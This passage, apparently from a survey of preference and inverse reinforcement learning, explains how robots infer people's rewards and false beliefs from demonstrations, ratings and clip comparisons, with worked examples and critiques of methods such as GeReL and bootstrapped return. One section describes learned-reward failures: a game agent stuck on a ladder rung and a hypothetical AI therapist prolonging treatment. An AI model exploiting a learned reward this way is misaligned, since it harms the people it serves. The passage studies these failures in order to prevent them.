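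A change to the cliff example shows that the two assumptions can fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose the ground really is slippery, with a 10% chance of a fall on the short route. That route is now worth −14, and the inland route is still worth −8. A walker who knew this and had no other preferences would take the short route on 0.25% of trips, but this walker takes it on 98.2%.

| | Robot that assumes the reward is known | Robot that assumes the dynamics are known |
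|---|---|---|
| Inferred belief about the chance of a fall | 0% | 10% |
| Inferred penalty for a fall in the walker's mind | 100 | 0 |
| Short route's inferred value to the walker | −4 | −4 |
| Predicted share of short trips | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| What the robot should explain | The ground is slippery | Falling is bad |

More trips won't help to choose between the two explanations, but common sense will. Almost everyone knows that falling off a cliff is bad, so the walker has more likely misjudged the ground. In the Sudoku game, a block stays where the player puts it, so a bad move more likely comes from a missed rule than from a false belief about where the block will go.

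Both robots could also be wrong. A walker might know about the slippery ground and the penalty but value the view from the edge at 10 points. This person would also value the short route at −4 and make exactly the same trips, and both robots would try to correct the walker.

### Learning about the world from someone's choices

So far the robot has known the real dynamics, but in a new place it may have to learn those as well. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a problem with three unknowns: the person's reward, the person's beliefs about the dynamics, and the real dynamics. Their method, known as SERD, scores each step of a demonstration by

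π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the probability of the person's choice, which depends on their reward and beliefs. The second is the probability of what happened next, which depends on the real dynamics. The method adjusts its estimates to make the whole set of demonstrations as probable as possible.

Herman and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the person's beliefs were correct. Under this assumption, the person's choices are evidence about the world. If someone always walks around a forest, the robot can infer that the forest may be hard to cross, even if it never sees anyone enter.

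In a test of this method, a simulated expert crossed a landscape based on a satellite image. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% in the forest. The method learned the reward and 45 numbers describing the dynamics. It needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that estimated the dynamics only from observed outcomes, and its estimates also worked better on a second satellite image.

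But if the person's beliefs are false, the robot may adopt them. For example, a robot might know that the walker doesn't dislike edges but know nothing about the cliff. It watches the walker go inland on 399 of 400 trips and take the edge safely once. From these choices, the robot estimates a 10% chance of falling. The one safe trip is only weak evidence against that estimate, because it would happen 90% of the time even if the estimate were right. The robot will conclude that the stable ground is slippery, and may warn other people about it.

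Reddy and colleagues tried a variant of SERD that dropped the assumption that the user's beliefs are correct and learned the reward and beliefs together. On simulated users with mixed-up buttons, this variant did better than chance but much worse than their method, which first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why it is hard to learn beliefs and reward together. An algorithm can make an expert's actions look sensible by assigning a higher reward to the states they lead to, or by assuming the expert is more optimistic about reaching good states. For example, the walker on the slippery cliff may love the view or may think they won't fall. Unless both estimates are constrained, the algorithm can't distinguish a high reward from false optimism.

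### Ratings from people who misjudge the robot

Gong and Zhang leave both the reward and the beliefs open and use prior probabilities to restrain them. Their method, GeReL, learns from ratings, so the person doesn't have to demonstrate anything. It assumes that the person imagines how the robot ought to behave, given their own reward function and their beliefs about what the robot can do. They then rate each demonstration by how closely it matches. For a demonstration of n steps, the expected rating is

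highest rating × [ π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ) ]^(1/n)

where π is the noisily rational policy the person has in mind. On a scale up to 10, if a demonstration has three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating is about 4.3. If all three were 0.9, it would be 9. Taking the nth root stops long demonstrations from getting low ratings just because they have more steps.

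The formula measures how predictable a demonstration is, which isn't quite the same as how good it is. If there are two equally good actions at every step, each has a probability of at most 0.5, so even a perfect demonstration scores at most 5 out of 10, although a real person would presumably give it 10.

Working out the exact probability of every combination of reward and beliefs would take too long, so GeReL uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions. Here the family has a bell curve for the reward weights and a separate distribution, called a Dirichlet, for the believed results of each action in each state. The algorithm repeatedly draws sample rewards and beliefs, calculates the ratings they predict, and adjusts the distributions to favour samples that predict the real ratings well without straying too far from the priors. Formally,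 it maximises

E[ log p(ratings, demonstrations, w, Θ) − log q(w, Θ) ]

where w stands for the reward weights, Θ for the person's beliefs, q for the simpler distribution, and E for the average over samples from q.

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL on simulated raters in a 7-by-7 grid. Some raters thought the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. Others had all four directions mixed up. The table gives the distance between the estimates and the truth, so lower is better.

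| Method | Reward error, up and down swapped | Belief error, up and down swapped | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error, all directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

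GeReL recovered the raters' beliefs almost perfectly and had roughly half the reward error of the methods that assumed correct beliefs. When the simulated raters confused the "up" and "down" actions, those methods learned rewards that favoured the wrong direction. This makes sense because a rater who wants the robot to go up, and thinks "down" will take it there, rates "down" highly. However, the test favoured GeReL because the simulated raters combined reward and belief in the same way that GeReL assumes people do.

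### Coffee, rain and an umbrella

Gong and Zhang then asked real people to rate a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but holding the umbrella may make it spill the coffee. One group watched a humanoid robot and the other watched a wheeled one, and both robots performed the same seven demonstrations. They set the true dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill. They recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12 in each after removing those who answered too quickly or failed an attention check.

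Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale. People who saw the humanoid rated a spill with the umbrella as more likely than people who saw the wheeled robot did (3.58 against 2.92, p = 0.047), although a spill was actually less likely with the humanoid. They also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

GeReL correctly inferred the direction of both differences from the ratings alone. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct estimated that people cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet, the opposite of what they had said.

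An invented example shows how the inferred preference can be reversed. Suppose everyone counts spilling the coffee as a loss of 10 points. People who see the humanoid expect a 40% chance of a spill with the umbrella and count a wet robot as a loss of 6 points, so the umbrella is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points to them. People who see the wheeled robot expect a 20% chance and count a wet robot as a loss of 4, so the umbrella is also worth 4 − 2 = 2 points to them. If the true chances are 10% for the humanoid and 30% for the wheeled robot, a learner that assumes everyone knows this will infer a loss of 2 + 1 = 3 points for a wet humanoid and 2 + 3 = 5 for a wet wheeled robot. The learner wrongly concludes that people mind a wet wheeled robot more, even though it estimates the umbrella's value correctly.

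The study is only weak evidence that GeReL can measure real preferences. The groups were small, and neither p-value would meet the usual 0.05 threshold after a standard correction for testing two questions. The researchers also checked only which group scored higher on each quantity, and random guessing would get any one of these comparisons right half the time. The study is better evidence that a robot can misjudge real people when it assumes their beliefs are correct, as happened here.

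### What the priors decide

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that GeReL's answer isn't unique and that learning beliefs along with rewards makes this problem worse. They point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result concerns people whose way of making decisions is unknown, whereas GeReL assumes a particular one. GeReL still relies on its priors to determine how much of the walker's detour comes from fear of slipping and how much from dislike of the edge.

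For the walker who goes inland on 99.75% of trips, the data show only that 100p + d = 10. Suppose the robot starts with bell-curve priors centred on zero for both the fear (100p) and the dislike (d). If it expects fears to vary by about 1 point between people and dislikes by about 5, its best estimate is that the walker believes the chance of falling is 0.4% and has a dislike of 9.6 points. If it expects the reverse, its best estimate is a believed chance of 9.6% and a dislike of 0.4 points. Two robots with these different priors will still disagree no matter how many trips past the same cliff they observe.

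Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, extends the approach to comparisons and suggests using the robot's own estimate of the dynamics as the prior for the person's beliefs. This is reasonable if most people are roughly right about the dynamics. But the more heavily the robot weights that prior, the more it will mistake a large false belief for a preference. In one of Gong's examples, the user of a waterproof delivery robot thinks rain will damage it and wants it to stay under cover. If the robot infers that the user simply likes covered paths, it will keep using them in sunshine.

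GeReL can also make the robot too sure of its answer, because it treats the reward and the beliefs as independent. At the cliff they are closely linked, since a larger fear means a smaller dislike. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that fear and dislike each contribute about 5 points, give or take 5, and then learns to within 1 point that they add up to 10. It should still be uncertain about each by about 3.6 points, but the best fit with two independent bell curves has an uncertainty of only about 1 point for each. In GeReL the designer fixes the spread of the reward weights in advance, so the robot can't learn from the ratings how uncertain it should be about them.

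### People who are still learning

These methods also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same while the robot collects data. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system but still find it hard to control. It is less reasonable for beginners. If a walker believes the chance of falling is 10% and goes inland 50 times, then hears that the ground is stable, lowers that belief to 0% and takes the edge 50 times, a robot that assumes one fixed belief will estimate that the walker believed 4% throughout.

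*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can work out from someone who is still learning what is best. The learner sees the reward of each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions.

Some learners have "no regret", which means that their average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can do about as well as such a learner by guessing that the learner's latest action is the best one. In a task with a single repeated choice and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 point more than the bound on the learner's loss.

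But the observer may never find out how good the other actions are. Someone who always orders the same dish may dislike the other dishes or like them just as much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any prediction method, there is a no-regret learner for which the average error in the estimated rewards never shrinks to zero.

The learner's mistakes make the problem easier. If the learner is noisily rational and the observer knows β, how often the learner chooses worse options shows how much worse those options seem to them. The observer can estimate these differences by counting how often the learner has chosen each action and taking logarithms. If the learner's own estimates approach the truth fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. At the fastest rate the theorem gives, watching for 100 times as long cuts the average error by a factor of a little under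 10. The guarantee is weaker when the learner very rarely chooses some actions.

In tasks with more than one state, the theorem recovers only Q, so the robot still has to separate the reward from the person's expectations. While the person is learning, their false beliefs still affect Q. Once their estimates are close to the truth, the robot can use the real dynamics to separate the two, although the reward will still be ambiguous in the way Cao and colleagues describe.

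Both results also require that people learn. A walker who fears the edge almost always goes inland, so they get little evidence about the edge. If the fear never fades, they keep losing about 4 points on nearly every trip, and neither guarantee applies.

### How an error about beliefs becomes an error about reward

Even a robot that models people's beliefs will estimate them imperfectly. At the cliff, each percentage point of error in the robot's estimate of the walker's expected chance of falling adds 1 point of error to its reward estimate, and watching more trips doesn't reduce that error.

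*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a related problem. The robot can't fully observe the state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities with a slightly wrong model. It then learns a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories, based on its own reconstruction of what happened in each. These probabilities are the robot's beliefs, not the person's, but errors in them can distort the learned reward in much the same way.

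They first limit how far the robot's probabilities can drift. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected error after t steps is at most

c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)

where c bounds the error that the faulty model adds at each step and α bounds how much of the old error carries over. With c = 0.02 and α = 0.5, the expected error never exceeds 0.04, however long the trajectory. With α = 0.9, it could reach 0.2. As long as α is below 1, halving the errors in the model's parameters halves the bound.

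Zolnouri and Cayci then split the bound on the reward error into three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and vanishes as people make more of them. The second comes from the faulty model and remains until someone improves the model, however many comparisons people make. The third is a small bias from a term they add to keep the calculation stable.

The theorem requires α to be below 1, which excludes some of the cases that matter most here. This condition holds only if the hidden state keeps changing in a way that gradually makes its past irrelevant, so that old errors fade. The stability of the ground at the cliff doesn't change from one step to the next, and neither does a stubborn walker's belief. For a hidden fact that never changes, the formula gives an α of at least 1, whatever the robot observes. The robot might still work out such a fact from good evidence,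 but the theorem doesn't limit how wrong its estimate could be in the meantime.

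## Can a person's comparisons reveal goals despite wrong beliefs?

Watching more trips past the cliff can't show whether a person avoids the edge because they fear falling or because they dislike being near it, but asking them to compare recordings might. Suppose the robot shows them two walkers who both reached the well safely, one along the edge and one inland. A person who judges only what happened has no reason to consider the risk, since nobody fell. They will prefer the edge trip if they only thought the ground was slippery, and the inland trip if they hate the drop. But people may not judge recordings that way, so the robot needs a model of how they do.

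### Three ways to score a clip

A clip is a short run of states and actions that ends in some state s_T. The theories below all assume that the person gives each clip a score and then chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1. They disagree about the score:

- Partial return: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)
- Cumulative advantage: Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)
- Bootstrapped return: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Partial return, which most methods that learn from comparisons use, adds up the reward within the clip and ignores everything afterwards. Cumulative advantage rates the decisions in the clip by adding up A*, which is Q* − V* under the best policy, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. Some researchers reverse the sign and call it regret. Bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the person's own estimate, V, of the reward still to come. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and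 Van Roy, 2024) proposes this score and allows V to be wrong.

### A corridor with a dead end

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the scores with an example in which a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a corridor has seven squares in a row, with the robot on square 2 and a treasure chest on square 7. Each step has a reward of −1, and opening the chest has a reward of 10. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, and clip B shows it taking two steps right. Square 1 is a dead end, but the person believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot stepping left from square 1 would appear on square 7.

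| Score | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, correct belief | −2 | 0 |
| Cumulative advantage, wrap-around belief | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct belief | 3 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, wrap-around belief | 8 | 5 |

After clip A, the mistaken person expects the robot to need only one more step, so the bootstrapped return is −1 + 9 = 8. Someone who knows about the dead end expects six more steps, so the bootstrapped return is −1 + 4 = 3. The partial return is the same for both people, so it can't explain why they disagree.

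Suppose a robot that knows the corridor learns from the mistaken person's choices. If it assumes partial return, it can explain the person's preference for square 1 only by inferring that the square is rewarding in itself. If it assumes cumulative advantage, it learns that "left" is the best action on squares 1 and 2. In the real corridor, "left" on square 1 pushes the robot against the wall, so the robot infers a reward under which pushing against the wall is better than walking to the chest.

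If a robot assumes that the person compares options by bootstrapped return, it estimates r and V separately. It can attribute the appeal of square 1 to a high V and plan using only r and the real corridor, so it walks right and opens the chest.

To separate the person's goals from their beliefs, the robot can ask them to compare clips that end in the same place. Suppose one clip goes from square 3 to square 1 and another from square 2 to square 1. V(1) adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out. The person will choose the shorter clip about 73% of the time, from which the robot can infer that each step subtracts 1 point, whatever the person believes is beyond the wall.

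### Two axioms and a theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, in general, a person's comparisons can reveal their goals despite wrong beliefs if two axioms hold. First, some reward function r(s, a) expresses what the person wants, so they prefer whichever endless future has the higher expected total reward. Second, the person imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and dynamics, and prefers clip 1 to clip 2 exactly when they would prefer the endless future that starts with clip 1 and continues as they imagine. The imagined policy and dynamics can be completely wrong, but under them the starting point must not affect how often each state comes up in the long run.

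The alignment theorem then has two parts. First, there is a pair (r, V) whose bootstrapped returns match the person's preferences between clips. Second, in any such pair, r also expresses the person's preferences between endless futures.

The first part follows from splitting an imagined future at the end of the clip. An endless future may have an infinite total reward, so the proof subtracts the long-run average reward from the reward at every step. This leaves a bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus a finite value for the clip's final state.

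The second part uses clips with a common ending, as in the corridor. If the person never makes random errors, their answers only rank the clips, so the proof uses repeated steps to measure the sizes of rewards. The proof sets the worst step's reward to 0 and the best step's to 1. If repeating some step 100 times is about as good as repeating the best step 60 times and the worst 40 times, that step is worth about 0.6. This determines r except for its scale and a constant added to every step.

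The constant doesn't change how endless futures compare with each other, but it can matter if an engineer uses the reward in a task that ends. Adding 2 points to every step in the corridor would make wandering worth 1 point a step, so a robot whose task ended when it opened the chest would never open it.

The theorem is consistent with the result that a robot can't separate reward from belief by observing actions. An action reveals only Q, which mixes the two. With clips, the robot can keep the ending the same and change the steps, or keep the steps similar and change the ending. Marklund and Van Roy stress that clips show outcomes as well as actions, so the person can judge to some extent whether they got what they wanted. The robot must still assume that people tend to choose the clips they like, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

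The choice of clips matters too. Suppose both clips in every pair start from the same square, and the robot's moves always work. Then a reward of 0 for each step left, −2 for each step right and 17 for the chest fits the answers as well as the true reward does, as long as the value of each square is also raised by the square's number. This is potential-based shaping again, and it does no harm in the same corridor because it follows the moves in the clips, not the moves the person imagines. But if somebody really joined the two ends, a robot on square 4 would take four steps left to the chest instead of three steps right. Pairs that start on different squares and end on the same one remove the ambiguity.

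### Two simulated people with one goal

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid where two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One had correct beliefs about the walls, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Each compared random clips of three states and chose between them using the noisily rational formula, with bootstrapped return as the score.

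The robot recovered the same reward from both people. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 for each square of a small grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1. However, the researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs with the same ending.

Multiplying the person's V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. If two endings differ by 8 points and the steps by only 1, the person chooses the clip with the better ending at least 99.9% of the time, whichever clip has the better steps. Each answer then gives almost no information about the steps. Making all the clips end in the same state sped up learning, especially when V was large.

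Both simulated people scored clips exactly as the robot assumed. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work despite false beliefs about walls, but not that real people use bootstrapped return.

### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

The evidence mostly suggests that people don't compare clips by partial return, the summed reward within each clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished clip by imagining how it will continue, and that expecting a bad continuation can reverse their choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by Knox and colleagues that regret predicts human comparisons better than partial return does.

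Neither point is a reason to prefer bootstrapped return over cumulative advantage. When nothing happens by chance and the person imagines the best possible continuation, a clip's cumulative advantage is its bootstrapped return minus the value of its starting state. So the two scores predict the same choice between any two clips that start in the same state, as the corridor table shows.

Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage predict different choices when luck is involved. Suppose a person at the cliff wrongly expects a 10% chance of a fall on the edge path but doesn't dislike the path itself. They compare the two safe trips to the well. Under bootstrapped return, the edge trip scores 4 points more because it was shorter and ended in the same place, so they choose it 98.2% of the time. Under cumulative advantage, it scores 6 points less because taking the edge path was a reckless decision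 that happened to turn out well, so they choose the inland trip 99.75% of the time. If the robot assumes bootstrapped return but the person judges by cumulative advantage, the robot will wrongly infer a 10-point dislike of the edge.

Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations lead to the right reward when the robot has unlimited data and knows the real dynamics.

| How the person chooses | Robot assumes partial return | Robot assumes cumulative advantage | Robot assumes bootstrapped return |
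|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Right | Can be wrong | Right |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Right | Right | Right |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Bootstrapped return | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption for the robot because it includes partial return as the case where V is zero everywhere. But none of the assumptions in the table helps with people who judge decisions using false beliefs.

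People may well judge decisions when they think they are teaching. In the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, participants who had seen the car crash favoured cautious clips. The researchers designed the clips to make people consider both how a learning car would behave in the same situations and what it might do after the clip ended. The first fits cumulative advantage and the second bootstrapped return, so the study can't show which one people used. A more direct test would be to show people complete, successful trips across ground they believe to be slippery.

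### Mistaking a means for an end

A robot that wrongly assumes partial return can badly misjudge a person's goals even if the person's beliefs are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and chooses them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

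In one common set-up, the robot provably mistakes value for reward. The person compares single steps from the same state and chooses by bootstrapped return, but the robot assumes the person chooses by partial return. With unlimited data that links all the states, the learned reward equals the value function V plus a constant. This happens because both clips share the reward of the starting state and differ only in their expected future, which the robot can represent only as reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

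The main example shows why a small amount of confusion can be enough. A robot waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to move, it has a small chance ε of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. If ε is 1% and M is 100, always moving on earns an average of about 0.97 points per step.

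Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1. Staying there seems to earn 5 points a step, while continuing round the loop seems to earn only about 1.03. The robot stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible result. If the learned reward is

r̂ = (1 − w) r + w V

then a w of just over 2% causes this failure with these numbers. Unlike potential-based shaping, this blend lets the robot collect the extra reward again at every step.

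A task is vulnerable when the robot can't return often to the states that people really want, and can stay in or near a state that is valuable only as a means. Marklund and colleagues point to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons between transcripts of professional therapy. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient stops coming. The therapist could therefore earn more learned reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient.

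The theorems cover only simple cases, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to rarely be an exact blend of r and V. The ladder is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, although it is only one game.

### If the imagined future changes

The second axiom requires the person to imagine the same policy and dynamics in every comparison. It is doubtful that people do this while the robot is learning, because they may expect it to do better as it improves. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) builds this change into its method by assuming that people estimate how well the policy they are watching will do after the clip, so V changes whenever the policy does.

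SP3O doesn't try to recover the person's reward. It converts the share of people who prefer each clip into a difference in score and uses that to improve the policy directly, so it needs fresh comparisons throughout training. If people's estimates of the future are wrong by at most ν, then with high probability the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

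where L is the number of steps in a clip, N is the number of steps people watch and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The last term is the effect of people's wrong estimates. With γ = 0.99, it falls from 96% of ν for clips of 5 steps to 61% for clips of 50. But longer clips mean fewer clips for the same viewing time, which increases the first term.

Assmus and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated running task, where the best clip length rose with the amount of feedback. They generated the preferences by computer and used the reward actually earned in the rest of each run as the estimate of future reward, so their experiments didn't test what happens when people hold a false belief.

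If a robot is meant to learn the reward, comparing clips that end in the same place offers some protection against the person's wrong beliefs. The person's V cancels within each question, even if it changes between questions. It doesn't cancel if the two clips make the person expect different futures from that place. Suppose one car wobbles up to a junction and another drives smoothly to the same spot. The person may expect the wobbling car to crash later and mark it down by 5 points. A robot that assumes one V for the junction will infer that wobbling itself lowers the reward by 5 points. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a related extension, in which the person is unsure about the dynamics and updates their beliefs after watching a clip.

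### If the reward itself depends on a belief

Bootstrapped return keeps a person's false beliefs out of the learned reward only if those beliefs concern what happens after the clip. Suppose the person wrongly thinks that birds nest along the inland path and that each walker does 10 points of damage. They will score the completed inland trip at −18 and the edge trip at −4. Both trips end the same way, so the robot will attribute the whole difference to the reward and avoid the inland path.

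Feelings can cause the same problem. Someone who believes the ground is slippery may find it unpleasant to watch a walker on the edge, even in a recording that ends safely. That unpleasantness is part of their reward for the clip, but it would disappear if they learned the ground was stable, so the robot has learned something that isn't a preference.

Van Roy says more generally that the person may attach rewards to states in their own mind, which they update differently from the robot. The robot then has to learn both what those states are and how much the person values them. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that tying reward to states the robot observes is a strong assumption, but they think it can be relaxed.

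### Asking what is realistic

A robot can also ask about beliefs separately. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking people which of two imagined motions is more physically realistic instead of which is better. In their example, one robot reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. A person may say the first robot did better, but should choose the second when asked which motion is more realistic.

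The method keeps the usual formula for comparisons but replaces the reward with the logarithm of each clip's probability under the robot's model of the dynamics:

score = Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts the model to make the clips people call realistic more probable. RENEW concentrates its questions where the robot's model is most uncertain, measured by how much the predictions of several versions of the model differ.

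RENEW aims to correct the robot, so it assumes that the person is right about the world, the reverse of what reward coaching assumes. But the same question could help a robot find out what a person believes. If a clip shows the robot leaving square 1 and appearing on square 7, someone who thinks the corridor wraps around will call it realistic, regardless of how much they care about treasure.

Asking which clip is more realistic would work less well at the cliff. If people chose exactly as the formula predicts, someone who expected a 10% chance of a fall would pick a clip of a fall over a clip of a safe crossing 10% of the time. A real person would probably pick the safe crossing every time. That would show only that they put the chance of a fall below 50%, but the walker's detour depended on whether it was above 4%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim at obvious errors, such as objects passing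 through walls, rather than fine physical detail.

In tests of the method, a computer always picked the motion closer to the truth. It took around a million comparisons to learn the dynamics of small puzzles from scratch about as accurately as from 1,000 ordinary observations, though on one sliding-tile puzzle the comparisons did far better. Repairing a partly trained model took far fewer comparisons. The table shows the percentage of moves the model predicted correctly in mazes after 1,600 comparisons.

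| Maze size | Before repair | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons chosen at random raised the pretrained model's error slightly, from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. In two tasks with continuous motion, random questions worked better than RENEW when each question compared two candidate motions. When each question ranked eight, RENEW did clearly better in one task, and the difference in the other was too uncertain to show which method was better.

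No people took part in these experiments. Human answers would be noisier, and what people want could affect their answers, since a person who hopes a shortcut exists may be quicker to believe that it does.

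## How can a robot find out that its own assumptions are wrong?

Asking people which motion looks realistic can correct a robot's model of the world, but the robot may have other faults. Its reward function may leave out something that matters, such as the nests along the cliff, or give it the wrong weight. Its model of how people choose may also be wrong, in which case it will misinterpret the choices even of someone whose preferences it could represent perfectly. Either fault can make a sensible person look mistaken to the robot. If the robot coaches people, it will then explain things they already know.

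### When no reward fits

Suppose the robot at the cliff has a reward function that covers only steps and falls, and it knows that the ground is stable. Whatever penalties it tries for a step and a fall, the edge path earns a higher reward, because it is shorter and nobody falls. If a walker goes inland on 9 trips out of 10, no reward the robot can represent explains it. The robot's best fit is β = 0, which predicts an even split between the routes and gives the ten trips a probability of about 0.1%. A rule that predicts "inland" 90% of the time gives them 3.9%, about 40 times as much.

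Since random mistakes never make the worse option the more common one, the robot is probably missing the walker's reason.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this idea into a test. The robot has a list of features, such as the distance from a cup to a table, and each candidate reward θ gives every feature a weight. The robot infers β together with θ instead of holding it fixed:

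P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

If the most probable β is below a set threshold for every θ, none of the robot's candidate rewards explains the person's input well, and the robot can flag the problem. The weights in every θ must have the same overall size. Otherwise the robot could double all the weights, halve β and make the same predictions, so the value of β would be meaningless.

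Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could respond to a flag by stopping to ask. In other settings, it could dismiss the input and carry on. Dismissing the input keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't correct the original fault. At the cliff, the robot could find out about the nests only by asking. If it dismissed the inland trips as noise, it would keep disturbing the birds, and if it treated them as the walker's error, it would encourage the walker to disturb them too.

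### A cup, a laptop and a missing feature

In the first of three studies by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it moved a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every reward, because none of its features described distance from a person.

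Two variations exposed weaknesses. With a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one such route, the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop, so it had no reason to signal a problem. In the other variation, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best motion lowers the cup immediately and then moves it just above the tabletop, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, but all 12 demonstrations together led it to the right reward.

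The other two studies, with 12 new people each, used corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot estimates β from how much effort the push wasted:

β = k / [ 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) ]

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Pushing the cup straight down brings it closer to the table efficiently, so β is high. A mostly sideways push that lowers the cup slightly does so inefficiently, so β is low, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

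The second study measured how β differed between the two kinds of push. The third compared a version of the robot that learned from every push with one that learned less from pushes with a low β. When the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, the second version ended up closer to the motion they had been told to teach (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two versions didn't differ significantly. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the second version (p = 0.0046) but didn't feel that it understood the task any better (p = 0.46). That makes sense, because it had avoided learning something false but still hadn't learned what people wanted.

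### Asking about what a demonstration left open

A robot can also have the right feature with the wrong weight. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at 10 cm one time and 40 cm the next. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy with the cup.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem by giving each feature i its own β:

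P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the total of feature i over the demonstration and θᵢ is its weight. If the product βᵢθᵢ is zero, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature (θᵢ = 0) or wasn't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0). Their method looks at how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour that did or didn't optimise the feature. A language model removes features that have nothing to do with the task. The robot then names the features it is still unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

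Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave new demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current best attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations in the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

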